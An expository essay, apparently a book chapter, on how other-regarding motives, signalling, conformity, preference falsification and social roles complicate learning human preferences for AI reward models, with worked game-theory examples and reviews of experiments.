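The respondent who cares about their lead fits this formula too. Own income plus k times the lead equals (1 + k) × own income − k × others' income, which is the same as spite up to a change of scale. As long as the weights are constant, no choice can distinguish a person who enjoys being ahead from one who dislikes other people's gains. Altruism can also cancel the wish to be ahead, so someone with both motives can look indifferent to others' income. These motives can be distinguished only if behaviour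 changes at the point where one person overtakes the other.

Sobel tests these formulas on the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other accepts the split, or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount and the proposer would offer next to nothing. In experiments, offers below a fifth are rare, responders reject some low offers, and more than half of all offers lie between 40% and 50%. Spite can explain some of this. A responder who puts a weight of −0.25 on the proposer's money would reject any offer below a fifth, since 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0. But spite doesn't explain why people often give money away when the other player has no power to refuse.

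Some behaviour also depends on how an outcome came about. Sobel imagines an executive, Paul, who sabotages his company's files after his boss fires him. A constant dislike of her income would not by itself explain why he waited until then. Fear of losing the job may have held him back, or being fired may have changed the weight he put on her welfare. Sobel calls the second possibility intrinsic reciprocity, a willingness to accept a loss in order to return kindness or unkindness. A formula that contains only final payoffs cannot represent it, because a kind act and an unkind one can lead to the same payoffs.

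### Learning the weights from choices

Researchers can estimate these weights if the options differ in what the other person gets. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis had 73 students play an online game in groups of four to eight. In each round, one student chose between two allocations of points, such as 5 for the chooser and 2 for a partner, or 3 for each. The partner could not affect the choice but tried to predict it. The computer drew all four numbers at random from 1 to 5. Each student made about 120 choices and predictions.

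Stanley and colleagues fitted 526 utility functions to the results. They generated these by switching 17 features on and off, including a term for the partner's points and separate terms for being behind and being ahead. A logistic formula like Bradley and Terry's converted utilities into probabilities of choosing each option. They compared the functions using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls when a function fits the data better and rises with each extra parameter. By convention, a difference of 10 decisively favors the function with the lower score.

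The winning function had seven parameters. Without its three exponents, which let large amounts count for more or less than in proportion, it amounts to

utility = a × own points + b × partner's points − envy × points behind − guilt × points ahead

Removing the partner's points from this function worsened the score by about 442. Treating envy and guilt as one dislike of inequality worsened it by about 233. Several functions that economists have relied on for decades, including Fehr and Schmidt's, ranked in the middle or lower.

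The researchers also simulated players with known weights to test whether their method could recover them. The correlation between true and estimated weights was 0.83 for own points, 0.86 for the partner's points, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt. The correlation was 0.67 for the exponent on the partner's points, but below 0.4 for the exponents on own points and on the gap between the players. So the method can estimate roughly how much an individual cares about a partner's points, but it is much less accurate at estimating how quickly their dislike of a gap grows as it widens.

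On average, the students disliked being ahead (0.26) far more than being behind (0.02), which seems to contradict Solnick and Hemenway. But a computer handed out the points at random, so having more of them conferred little standing. Students who might meet the same partner again also had a reason to look generous. The weight a person puts on being ahead probably varies with the good and the other people involved, so estimates from a game of points may not apply well to cars.

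The winning function applies exponents to the differences in points between the two options, so an option's utility depends on the alternative. This is awkward for reward models, because a Bradley–Terry model needs a single score for each option, whatever the alternative. A five-parameter function that meets this requirement fitted worse by 188, but it still includes altruism, envy and guilt, and it fitted much better than all the older functions. The study therefore gives good evidence that a model can learn other-regarding terms from choices when there is one other person, whose payoff is shown on the screen.

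### Two assistants and a status good

Knowing a user's preferences exactly may still not be enough. Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours who compare themselves with each other, and each has an AI assistant that shops for them. A fashionable watch costs 3. Buying it raises the buyer's standing by 5 and lowers the other's by 5. If both buy one, the changes in standing cancel out and each has still paid 3. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

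| | Ben doesn't buy | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana doesn't buy** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **Ana buys** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If Ben doesn't buy the watch, Ana gets 2 with it and 0 without it. If he does, she gets −3 with it and −5 without it. Her assistant should therefore buy the watch whatever Ben does, and his assistant should do the same for him. Each assistant serves its user's preference correctly, but both users end up at −3, when they could have stayed at 0 if neither had bought.

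Harvard Magazine reports a worry of Solnick and Hemenway's that if people want to look better than others, insurance that covers cosmetic surgery might force everyone to spend money just to keep their relative position. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this structure to countries racing to build more capable AI. Each country's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, and work on safety slows capability down. Each country therefore cuts safety to the minimum, even though both would do better with more of it. A country gains from speeding up whatever the value of ψ, because its own capability counts in full, but ψ determines how much this hurts the rival. If ψ is above 1, as in the watch example, where it is 2.5, equal progress by both countries leaves both less secure.

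### What a reward model learns when it sees only the user

Ana gains 2 if she buys a watch and loses 5 if Ben buys one. When she decides whether to buy, Ben's purchase is the same under both options, so the −5 cancels out of the difference between them. A Bradley–Terry model learns the gap of 2 and predicts her choices well, but it cannot learn that Ben's watch bothers her. Adding Ben's purchases as an input would not help if they are the same for both options in every comparison.

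A trial of the assistant wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the developer gives it to Ana alone, she gains 2 and the trial succeeds, but if everyone gets it, each user loses 3.

Asking people how satisfied they are can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the developer collects ratings on two streets, one where everybody owns the watch and one where nobody does. The owners report −3 and the others report 0. A model that uses only whether each person owns the watch would estimate that owning it makes people worse off by 3. An assistant that followed this model would leave its user without a watch, and therefore at −5 whenever the neighbour bought one.

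The model also fails when the reference group changes. Suppose an employee's utility is their income plus half their lead over their colleagues' average income, in thousands of dollars. They earn 60 at a firm where the average is 50, so their utility is 65. A model trained on their choices there learns that each extra thousand is worth 1.5. Another firm, where the average is 90, offers them 70. The model predicts a gain of 15, but their utility would fall from 65 to 60. If their present firm gave everyone a rise of 10 instead, the model would again predict a gain of 15, but the true gain would be 10.

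Adding the colleagues' average as an input would correct both predictions, provided the training data included choices between jobs with different averages. Solnick and Hemenway's questions and Stanley and colleagues' games have this property, but a dataset in which people only compare things for themselves does not.

The developer would also have to know whose incomes to enter. If the employee kept comparing themselves with their old colleagues after moving, the original prediction of 15 would be right. Sobel considers choosing the comparison group a serious difficulty for the whole family of models. Experimenters typically assume that a player cares about the other player's money but not the experimenter's, and an economist studying wages must decide whether workers compare themselves with managers, all other workers, or only people in similar jobs. The modeller has to choose the group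 before fitting the weights, and the fit may look good even if the choice is wrong.

Even a perfectly repaired assistant, which knows about the −5, should still buy a watch, because Ana can't stop Ben from buying by going without. But knowing about the −5 makes an agreement possible. Both users would gain 3 if both assistants held back, while an assistant that has learned only the gap of 2 would treat such an agreement as a loss. The agreement needs enforcement, because each side would gain 2 by breaking it. A tax of more than 2 on watches would be enough. Repetition would also work if a new watch came out every season and each assistant permanently stopped cooperating after a betrayal. Cheating would then gain 2 once and lose 3 in every later season, which isn't worth it if the chance of another season is always at least 40%.

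If one company made both assistants, it could train them on the total of its users' outcomes, leaving aside whether a wish to outrank the neighbours deserves any weight. Each purchase would then count as 2 for the buyer and −5 for the neighbour, a total of −3, so neither assistant would buy. But Ana would have a reason to switch to a competitor's assistant that would buy her the watch.

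## Choices and answers meant for an audience

Ana's watch raises her standing only if the neighbours see her wearing it. Signalling means choosing something partly for what it shows others about the chooser, so being seen in a certain way is part of what the person wants. Preference falsification means stating, under social pressure, a preference that differs from the one privately held. The person would act on the private preference if the pressure went away.

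A record of behaviour often can't show which of the two is going on. Tom, a junior lawyer, stays at the office until eight when his manager is in and leaves at six when she is away. He may want her to know how dedicated he is. Or he may think the long hours are pointless and be afraid to show it. Suppose the manager moves to another building and can no longer see when anyone leaves. Tom now goes home at six every day, whichever motive he had. But if he was signalling, he has lost something he wanted, and if he was hiding his opinion of the hours, he is relieved. (Letting him ask for privacy would be a worse test, because the request would tell his manager something too.)

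Tom therefore privately prefers to leave at six in both cases. An AI assistant that found him a way to leave unseen would help the frightened Tom, but the ambitious Tom would rather it scheduled an email to his manager for 7:55 p.m., so that he seemed to be working late.

### Why people with different tastes choose alike

A strong enough wish for esteem can make people with different tastes behave identically. In *A Theory of Conformity*, Bernheim (1994) modelled people who get intrinsic utility from the choice itself and further utility from esteem, which depends on what others believe about their tastes. Others can't observe those tastes directly, so they infer them from choices.

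Patel and Cartwright (2009), in *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs*, work through a version about working hours. Each worker has an ideal working day of t hours, somewhere between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. A worker who works h hours, and whom others believe to have an ideal of b, gets

utility = −(h − t)² − E × (10 − b)²

The first term is the penalty for departing from one's own ideal. The second is the esteem a worker loses by seeming lazier, or more obsessed with work, than the most admired worker, whose ideal is 10 hours. E is the weight on esteem. If others are unsure about b, the worker gets the average esteem over the possible values of b.

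When E is 0.25, workers move their hours towards 10 but still differ. Someone with an ideal of 5 hours works 6.5, and only people with that ideal do, so everyone can tell what that person's ideal is. When E is 1.25, one possible outcome is that everybody with an ideal of 2 hours or more works exactly 10.5.

A worker whose ideal is 6 hours loses 4.5², or about 20, by working 10.5 hours. Others can tell only that her ideal lies between 2 and 20. The average loss of esteem over that range is 28, or 35 after applying the weight of 1.25, so her total loss is about 55. If she works 7 hours instead, her discomfort falls to 1. But the only people who work about 7 hours have an ideal of just under 2, so others assume she does too, and she loses 1.25 × 8², or 80, in esteem. She conforms because a shorter day would make her look much lazier than she is. People with an ideal of 16 also conform, to avoid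 looking as if they neglect their families.

The norm in this example differs from the admired 10 hours. Many norms are possible, and Patel and Cartwright concede that the model can't predict which one a group will end up with. They suggest that norms may themselves be arbitrary, as clapping to show appreciation seems to be.

The result depends heavily on how people interpret unusual behaviour. Nobody in the conforming outcome works 9 hours, so the theory needs an extra assumption about what others would think of someone who did. If they assumed that her ideal was 2 hours, the lowest among those who conform, our worker would lose 89. If they assumed that she worked 9 hours because she liked to, she would lose only about 10, which is too little to make her follow the norm. Patel and Cartwright argue that people often judge in this naive way, because they attribute what others do to character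 and underrate social pressure. Naive observers make conformity less likely and reduce the number of possible norms.

Like a naive observer, a reward model trained on these workers' hours would infer that nearly everyone's ideal working day is 10.5 hours, when their ideals range from 2 to 20.

Both versions of Tom appear in this model. Suppose the firm hides everyone's hours, so people can only assume that each worker is average. Each worker then works their ideal day and loses about 42 in esteem. This is an improvement for the worker with an ideal of 6, who was losing 55. But a worker with an ideal of 10 was losing only about 35, because working a normal day showed that he wasn't one of the laziest, so he would be worse off without the audience. The two had worked the same hours for years under the same pressure, and their utility functions differed only in t.

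People may also conform because their tastes have changed. Bernheim and Exley, in *Understanding conformity*, note that economists mostly explain conformity through beliefs, as in the model above, while other social sciences take changing tastes seriously. Workers who had come to like a 10.5-hour day would keep working those hours after the firm hid the records.

### A wristband and a credit card

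People also signal by avoiding things. *Who Drives Divergence?* (Berger and Heath, 2008) describes a field experiment with yellow wristbands, which were in fashion in 2004. Researchers first sold the wristbands to students in one Stanford dormitory. A week later they began selling them in a neighbouring dormitory, which had a stronger academic focus and, according to the magazine Knowledge at Wharton, a reputation as the "geek" dorm. Within a week of students there adopting the wristband, the number of students wearing it fell by 32% in the first dormitory and by 6% in a comparison group.

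The comparison group makes it unlikely that students had simply grown bored. But there were so few dormitories that some local event could have contributed. Students might also drop anything that becomes common, no matter who else wears it. Berger and Heath conclude from seven studies in all that people diverge from other groups to avoid signalling an identity they don't want.

A high download count drew people to a song in Music Lab, but the geeks' purchase of the wristband made it less appealing to students in the dormitory. Another person's choice can therefore make an option more or less attractive, depending on who that person is. A reward model trained on the students' choices before and after the purchase would assign the wristband a lower reward afterward, though the wristband was the same.

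Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, in *Status Goods*, separated a product's value as a signal from its other benefits more cleanly. They worked with an Indonesian bank that markets platinum credit cards to high-income customers. The bank offered some customers the platinum card and others a nondescript product with the same benefits. About 21% of the first group accepted, compared with about 14% of the second. This first experiment covered 835 people, according to *The Demand for Status Goods in Indonesia*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Since the benefits were the same, the gap of about 7 percentage points estimates the share of customers who wanted the card for its status. Bursztyn and colleagues also found from transaction data that customers were more likely to use platinum cards in social settings, as one would expect if they wanted other people to see the cards.

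The later experiments were smaller, with between 93 and 405 participants. One found evidence that a status card is worth less to its holder when others have it too, as with the watches. Another found suggestive evidence that raising people's self-esteem reduces their demand for status goods. If so, customers buy the card partly to reassure themselves, and it would keep some of its value as a signal to them even if nobody else saw it.

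A preference learner could handle the platinum card fairly easily by treating the card's appearance as a feature. Signalling is harder to learn when the meaning of a choice changes while its features stay the same, as with the wristband.

### Kuran on private and public preferences

In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure. Sixteen months later he fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that such revolutions surprise everyone because people who dislike a government hide it from one another.

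In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference x between 0, the government's position, and 1, the opposition's. This is the position they would take in a secret ballot. In public they back one side or the other, and their utility from doing so is

utility = reputation + integrity

Reputation is what they gain from being known to support that side, and it grows with the number of people who publicly support that side. Integrity is higher the closer their public position is to x. The outcome of the struggle doesn't affect their decision, because one person has almost no influence on it.

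For a simple version, let reputation equal the share of people on the same side, and let integrity equal 1 minus the distance between the public and private positions. If a share S of the population publicly supports the opposition, then

backing the government gives (1 − S) + (1 − x)

backing the opposition gives S + x

The second is at least as large as the first when S + x is 1 or more. So a person with a private preference of 0.7 has a threshold of 0.3, meaning they wait until 30% of the population has come out for the opposition. People who like the opposition less need to see more support for it before they join.

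Suppose ten people have private preferences of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, and join when they are indifferent. Their thresholds, counted in people already protesting, are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first person starts protesting alone. The second joins after seeing one protester, the third after seeing two, and so on until all ten are protesting.

Suppose the second person liked the opposition slightly less, with a private preference of 0.8 rather than 0.9. Their threshold is now 2. The first person still protests, but everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters, so no one joins.

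| | Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | Thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average private preference** | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| **Secret ballot** | 5 for the opposition, 4 for the government, 1 undecided | 5 for the opposition, 4 for the government, 1 undecided |
| **Public support for the opposition** | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

People in both groups falsify their preferences. In the stalled group, four people who favour the opposition pretend to support the government. In the other, four people who favour the government end up protesting against it. Kuran's account of Iran includes both kinds of pretence, since many of the Shah's supporters also went over to Khomeini as his victory became likely.

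The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the 100-person version of this comparison in 1978. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, changed two of its assumptions. They let people who had joined drop out again, and they made everyone act slightly at random. Each person's probability of joining follows a logistic curve in the gap between the number already acting and that person's threshold. Surprisingly, a small amount of randomness made crowds more predictable. In the stalled group of ten, one person who joins too early is enough to restart the cascade, so a missing threshold matters less.

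Kuran's theory is difficult to test against history. Nobody measured what Iranians privately wanted in 1977, and if millions had sincerely changed their minds within a year, the protests would have looked the same. *Now out of Never*, in which Kuran applied the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, relies on a similar gap between private and public preferences. As with Stigler and Becker's consumption capital, an analyst who can't observe the hidden quantity can usually find values of it that fit. The model does show that we can infer very little about private support from public support alone. In the table, the same secret ballot is compatible with public support of 10% and of 100%. Estimating private votes from public ones therefore requires further assumptions or data.

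### What Saudi husbands thought other husbands thought

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment that measured people's private opinions separately from their beliefs about other people's opinions. The researchers gathered about 500 young married men, in groups, in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, when husbands there usually had the final word on whether their wives took a job.

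In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of them underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. Some months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

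This is better evidence than the history of revolutions, because the researchers intervened only on what men believed about each other and did so at random. In Kuran's terms, they raised the expected S without intervening on x, though x may have changed too. A man who hears that most of his peers approve may reasonably conclude that a working wife would be safer or happier than he had feared, which is learning rather than relief from pressure. The private answers also had an audience of sorts, because the researchers would read them.

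The uninformed men are the worrying case for preference learning. A reward model trained on their choices would predict that most husbands prefer a gift card to a working wife. Some of them do, but others were acting on a mistaken belief about their neighbours, and an assistant that advised other husbands based on these choices would help to sustain that belief.

### What people believe about their own choices

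People who answer questions about AI systems face much weaker pressure than a husband in Riyadh or a protester in Tehran, but their stated reasons still don't match their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. Each participant compared 15 pairs of emails and chose the one in each pair that they would rather have AI help with. The emails came from 16 scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine.

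Lai and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 750 choices and found that the resulting scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with effort and none with urgency. Yet participants ranked urgency as the most important of the four features. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but 66% of participants mentioned it when looking back over the whole task.

The paper's phrase "complete preference inversion" overstates the result. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, nearly a tie. To test how well stated preferences predict choices, the researchers turned the rankings into weights of 40% for urgency and 30% for effort, which exaggerated this small difference. These weights predicted 57.7% of choices, against 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour, which had an advantage because they were derived from the participants'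 own comparisons. Participants were wrong about urgency, but most knew that effort mattered.

The size of the error varied with how comfortable people felt with AI. Stated and actual priorities were almost unrelated among people who reported high comfort (a correlation of 0.09) and negatively correlated among those who reported low comfort (−0.55). Everyone in the low-comfort group ranked urgency first, and on average they put effort close to last. How often people used AI and how much email they handled made no significant difference. Lai and colleagues don't report the size of the low-comfort group, and its average ranks could have come from only four people, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

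They offer two explanations. One is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. "I need help meeting deadlines" sounds more professional than "I want to avoid hard thinking", and people who are uneasy about using AI may feel more need for a respectable excuse. The other is that people misjudge their own reasons. Urgent emails are easy to remember because they are stressful, so people overestimate how much urgency affected their choices.

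The first explanation would make the rankings a mild form of preference falsification, but the evidence for it is weak. Participants made their choices, gave their reasons and filled in the survey for the same researchers, who never varied the audience. If people were ashamed of wanting to save effort, it is odd that effort ranked so close to first and that many openly gave the email's complexity as their reason. People who are less comfortable with AI might also have less practice at thinking about when it is useful. The exit survey asked whether participants worried about what coworkers would think of their using AI, and those answers would test the social explanation more directly than general comfort does.

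### When stated priorities do match ratings

Another possible cause is that researchers and raters mean different things by the same word, as a much larger dataset suggests. The dataset, PRISM, is a public collection of conversations between raters and language models from late 2023. Raters first said how important seven qualities were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated answers from up to four models to the same opening prompt. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities of 1,396 raters with their ratings of 29,347 answers.

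Of the measured features, length had the strongest link to ratings, though the survey did not cover it. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for the other measured features. To test whether raters rewarded the qualities they said they valued, Chen and colleagues measured each quality in two main ways. The first used simple text features, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for being factual. Raters who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably reward its stand-in more. The average effect was 0.08 points, well within the margin of error.

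The researchers then measured each quality by how other raters had perceived the model that wrote the answer. The effect rose to 0.93 points and was clearly different from zero. It disappeared when they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, so it wasn't just due to some models being better at everything. People who said that creativity mattered tended to favour models that others found creative. They had reported their priorities with some accuracy, but the researchers' earlier word counts had failed to capture what raters meant by "creative".

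Raters also knew something about their taste in length when they had a reason to mention it. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later rewarded length less, but Chen and colleagues found no detectable relation between raters' priorities among the seven abstract qualities and how much they rewarded length. None of this helped much in predicting individual choices. A model that treated all raters alike ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of raters in general raised it by 1.11.

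Chen and colleagues consider limited self-insight, poorly matched measures, the effects of averaging, and changes of context as explanations, but not social desirability. It may well play some part, since nearly everyone says they want factual answers and few people would say in a survey that they like being flattered. But if all raters overstated their love of facts by the same amount, the differences between them would still predict their ratings just as well. Social desirability would weaken the link between stated preferences and ratings only if it affected some raters more than others. The improvement from a better measure also suggests that much of the apparent gap came from the measure rather than the raters.

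Together, the two studies are better evidence for ordinary limits of self-knowledge and crude measurement than for concealment. An experiment could settle the question by randomly telling some participants that colleagues will read their reasons and others that nobody will be able to link the reasons to them. Privacy should reduce concealment, but it wouldn't help people who don't know why they chose an email.

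### Raters who answer for their employer

Raters paid to produce training data have an audience whose opinion affects their income. For Ouyang and colleagues' project, OpenAI selected contractors partly by how closely their answers on a screening test matched the researchers' answers. A rater who wants more work therefore has a reason to guess what the company prefers.

A rater falsifies a preference when the company wants the rater's own opinion and the rater gives a guess at the company's opinion instead. Following the company's instructions to put truthfulness ahead of politeness isn't falsification, because the rater is then reporting how well an answer meets the company's standard, and nobody is misled.

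Raters who choose with an audience in mind could reverse the preference that a model learns. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters privately prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, but half of those 60 choose the gentle answer because they think the company would like it. The data then contains 30 choices for the blunt answer and 70 for the gentle one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the private preferences would put the blunt answer ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The same model fitted to the recorded choices would put it behind by about 0.85. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers doesn't help, because random answers pull a majority towards an even split without reversing it.

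Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem and might hide it. Two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time if everyone answered sincerely, 58% of the time in the distorted data, and always if all 60 gave way.

It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. Studies in dormitories, banks and Riyadh show that people adjust their choices to what others will think, but they don't measure how large the effect is for someone paid by the hour to compare two chatbot answers at home. Lai and colleagues studied imagined emails, and the PRISM raters gave their own views and had no employer's answer to match. Agreement rates like those in Ouyang and colleagues' study can't show whether raters agree because they have the same tastes or because they make the same guesses about what the company wants.

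A company could estimate part of the effect by telling a random half of its raters that it will review their individual answers, and the other half that it will see only totals. If the two groups answered differently, fear of review would be affecting their answers. But the comparison would miss the influence on raters who think their job is to serve the company's taste, because they would answer the same way in either group.

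## Preferences that change with roles and norms

A rater who thinks her job is to apply the company's taste may pick a gentle answer at work and a blunt one for herself at home. Both choices are sincere, so having her choose in private wouldn't show which is her real preference.

A role is a social position, such as judge, parent or rater, that carries expectations about how its holder decides. A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same. If choices depend on roles and norms, a single score for each option can fail to describe many people's choices, as it did for the judge who favours friends at home but not in court.

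### Sunstein's doubts about preferences

In *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an imaginary Californian, John Jones. Jones has smoke alarms in three rooms, always wears a seatbelt and bought a Volvo partly because it is safe. He also enjoys cycling on busy city streets, though he has heard about collisions there, and he doesn't worry about earthquakes. He finds recycling irritating and doesn't do it, but he wants the government to make it compulsory. Sunstein thinks there is no simple answer to whether Jones is cautious or reckless, or to how much he values his own life.

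Sunstein argues that "preference" can mean either a choice or something behind the choice, and he sees problems with both meanings. We can predict little about what a person will do in a new setting from a list of their past choices. What lies behind those choices is a mix of tastes, aspirations, judgements, whims and responses to norms, and different parts of it matter in different settings. Sunstein concludes that preferences are "constructed, rather than elicited, by social situations", and that for many purposes we would do better without the concept of a preference.

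One of Sunstein's examples is an experiment by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. Before reaching their cars, some drivers saw a stranger pick up a fast-food bag from the street and put it in a bin. Almost none of the drivers who saw this and noticed the flyer threw it on the ground, while more than a third of the others did. Sunstein thinks that saying the first group had a stronger preference for bins wouldn't exactly be false, but it wouldn't explain much.

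Roles affect choices by allowing some reasons and excluding others. A lawyer may reveal a client's secret to prevent a crime, but not to make money. An English teacher may not rank students by their looks or their families.

Jones's behaviour is weaker evidence than the drivers', because a single set of preferences can explain much of it. Suppose that he lives in a town of 1,000 households, that each household that recycles is worth 0.01 to him, and that the irritation of sorting his own rubbish is a loss of 3. If he recycles voluntarily, he loses 2.99 overall. If the law makes everyone recycle, he gains 10 and loses 3. He should therefore leave his own rubbish unsorted and vote for the law. Sunstein makes a similar point when he says that people may think their own behaviour hardly matters while laws make a great deal of difference. Other things Jones does may be explained by the fact that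 smoke alarms are cheap and cycling is fun.

An economist can apply the same approach to the drivers and say that the stranger added a penalty for littering by making them expect disapproval. That may well be right, but the penalty depends entirely on what the drivers believe about other people, so anyone who wants to predict littering has to find out those beliefs.

### Preferences with conditions attached

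The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of such beliefs. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

1. They believe that enough other people follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
2. They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, which is a normative expectation. Some people also need to believe that others may punish or reward them.

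A preference of this kind is conditional on what the person expects others to do. Bicchieri's example is a man who tells the truth almost automatically. If someone asks him what he would do in a world where people systematically lie, he may realise for the first time that he would lie too. By contrast, Bicchieri brushes her teeth whatever she expects other people to do, so brushing is a habit rather than a norm.

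Conditional preferences can change a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that led Ana and Ben to buy watches. Suppose two players each get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about money defects whatever the other does. Now suppose that a player believes others expect her to cooperate, and that cheating someone who cooperates would cause her discomfort worth d dollars. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, then

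cooperating gives 3p

defecting gives (4 − d)p + (1 − p)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p is 1/d or more. If d is 3.5, she cooperates whenever she thinks p is at least about 29%. She will probably cooperate with colleagues she trusts and defect among strangers she doesn't trust, even though d is the same in both places. A reward model trained on her choices at work would represent her as generous, while one trained on her choices elsewhere would represent her as selfish.

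Like Sobel's intrinsic reciprocity, a conditional preference doesn't fit a utility function that contains only final payoffs. As Bicchieri and Sontuoso point out in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, a conditional preference depends on beliefs, so a developer would have to record those as well.

A norm can shape behaviour even when nobody is seen following it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who had strong norms of returning favours and sharing food. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and they hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with. Later anthropologists have disputed Turnbull's portrait of the Ik, but the example still illustrates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm that observed this behaviour would infer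 that the Ik liked being alone and working in the dark, when they were in fact avoiding obligations to others.

### Acting as the role requires

Bicchieri's norm follower still compares what she would get from each action. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen describe people who often make no such comparison. *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) begins with a dispute between two accounts of what drives human action. One is a logic of anticipated consequences, in which people bring preferences to a situation and pick the action with the best expected result. The other is a logic of appropriateness, which *The logic of appropriateness* (Olsen and March, 2004) defines as following rules that people see as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate, given their role or identity and the type of situation.

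A football referee who supports one of the teams might award a penalty against it because that is what a referee does after a foul. Organizations and Markets' *The Logic of Appropriateness* (2007), a blog post, lists the questions such a person asks, including "Who or what am I?" and what is appropriate for someone like that. Leibo and colleagues' theory of people as pattern-completers uses nearly the same questions. The blog post adds that the logic of appropriateness gives people more agency than some older theories of roles do. The referee has to work out which rule applies, and might get it wrong.

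A referee may award a penalty because his role requires it, but he may also want to keep his job. Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, objects that March and Olsen's two logics overlap considerably, and that it is hard to tell whether they are meant as theories, perspectives or idealised types. If a referee can award the same penalty for either reason, watching him do it won't tell us which logic he followed.

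An example in Anderson's *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000) suggests a way to combine reasoning about consequences with acting from a role. Members of the US Congress send bills through committees because that is usually the best way to pass a law, but their aim of passing laws comes from their role. Legislators who cared only about themselves could collect their salaries and do nothing. Voters might throw them out for this, but Anderson asks why purely self-interested voters would bother to vote.

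In this example, a legislator's role gives her a goal, and she works out how to achieve it by ordinary calculation. Inverse reinforcement learning could infer the goal from her record and predict her votes well. Its predictions would go wrong once she retired, because she would stop pursuing a reward that the algorithm had attributed to her rather than to her role.

### Identity inside a utility function

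Some economists prefer to put the role into the utility function. Sunstein says that a choice depends on the option's intrinsic value, on its effect on the chooser's reputation, and on its effect on how choosers see themselves. Bernheim's model of conformity covers the first two. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, add the third. The utility of person j is

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

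and the identity term inside it is

Iⱼ = Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, εⱼ, P)

Their discussion of women trial lawyers, based on a study by the sociologist Jennifer Pierce, illustrates most of the terms.

| Term | Meaning | For a woman trial lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| aⱼ | Her own actions | Intimidating a witness |
| a₋ⱼ | Other people's actions | A colleague mocking her at the office party |
| cⱼ | The social categories she assigns to herself and everyone else | "Woman" and "lawyer" |
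| εⱼ | Her given characteristics | Her height and voice |
| P | Prescriptions, which set out how people in each category should behave and what the ideal member is like | Lawyers should be ruthless; women should not |
| Iⱼ | Her identity, or self-image | How far she feels she is living up to both |

A female lawyer's actions affect her utility both directly and through her self-image. Intimidating a witness may raise her utility directly by winning the case. It also follows the prescription for lawyers but violates the one for women, so it could improve or harm her self-image. One partner told Pierce that to be a lawyer she had shut the female part of herself in a box. Belonging to a category with high social status can also improve a person's self-image.

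Other people's actions enter the identity term because they can threaten a person's identity. Akerlof and Kranton ran a telephone survey about a male carpenter who teases a female colleague, and 84% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that he did so because he felt less masculine. This is only indirect evidence for the model, because the carpenter was invented and the survey measures what the public believes about such men.

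In Akerlof and Kranton's account, people follow prescriptions mostly to maintain their sense of who they are, while in Bicchieri's they follow norms because of what they expect from others. The two accounts could lead to different predictions about a judge who learns that most other judges favour their friends. If her preference for impartiality is conditional on what she expects from other judges, it should weaken. If impartiality is part of her self-image, she should remain impartial, at least until the news changes her idea of what a judge is.

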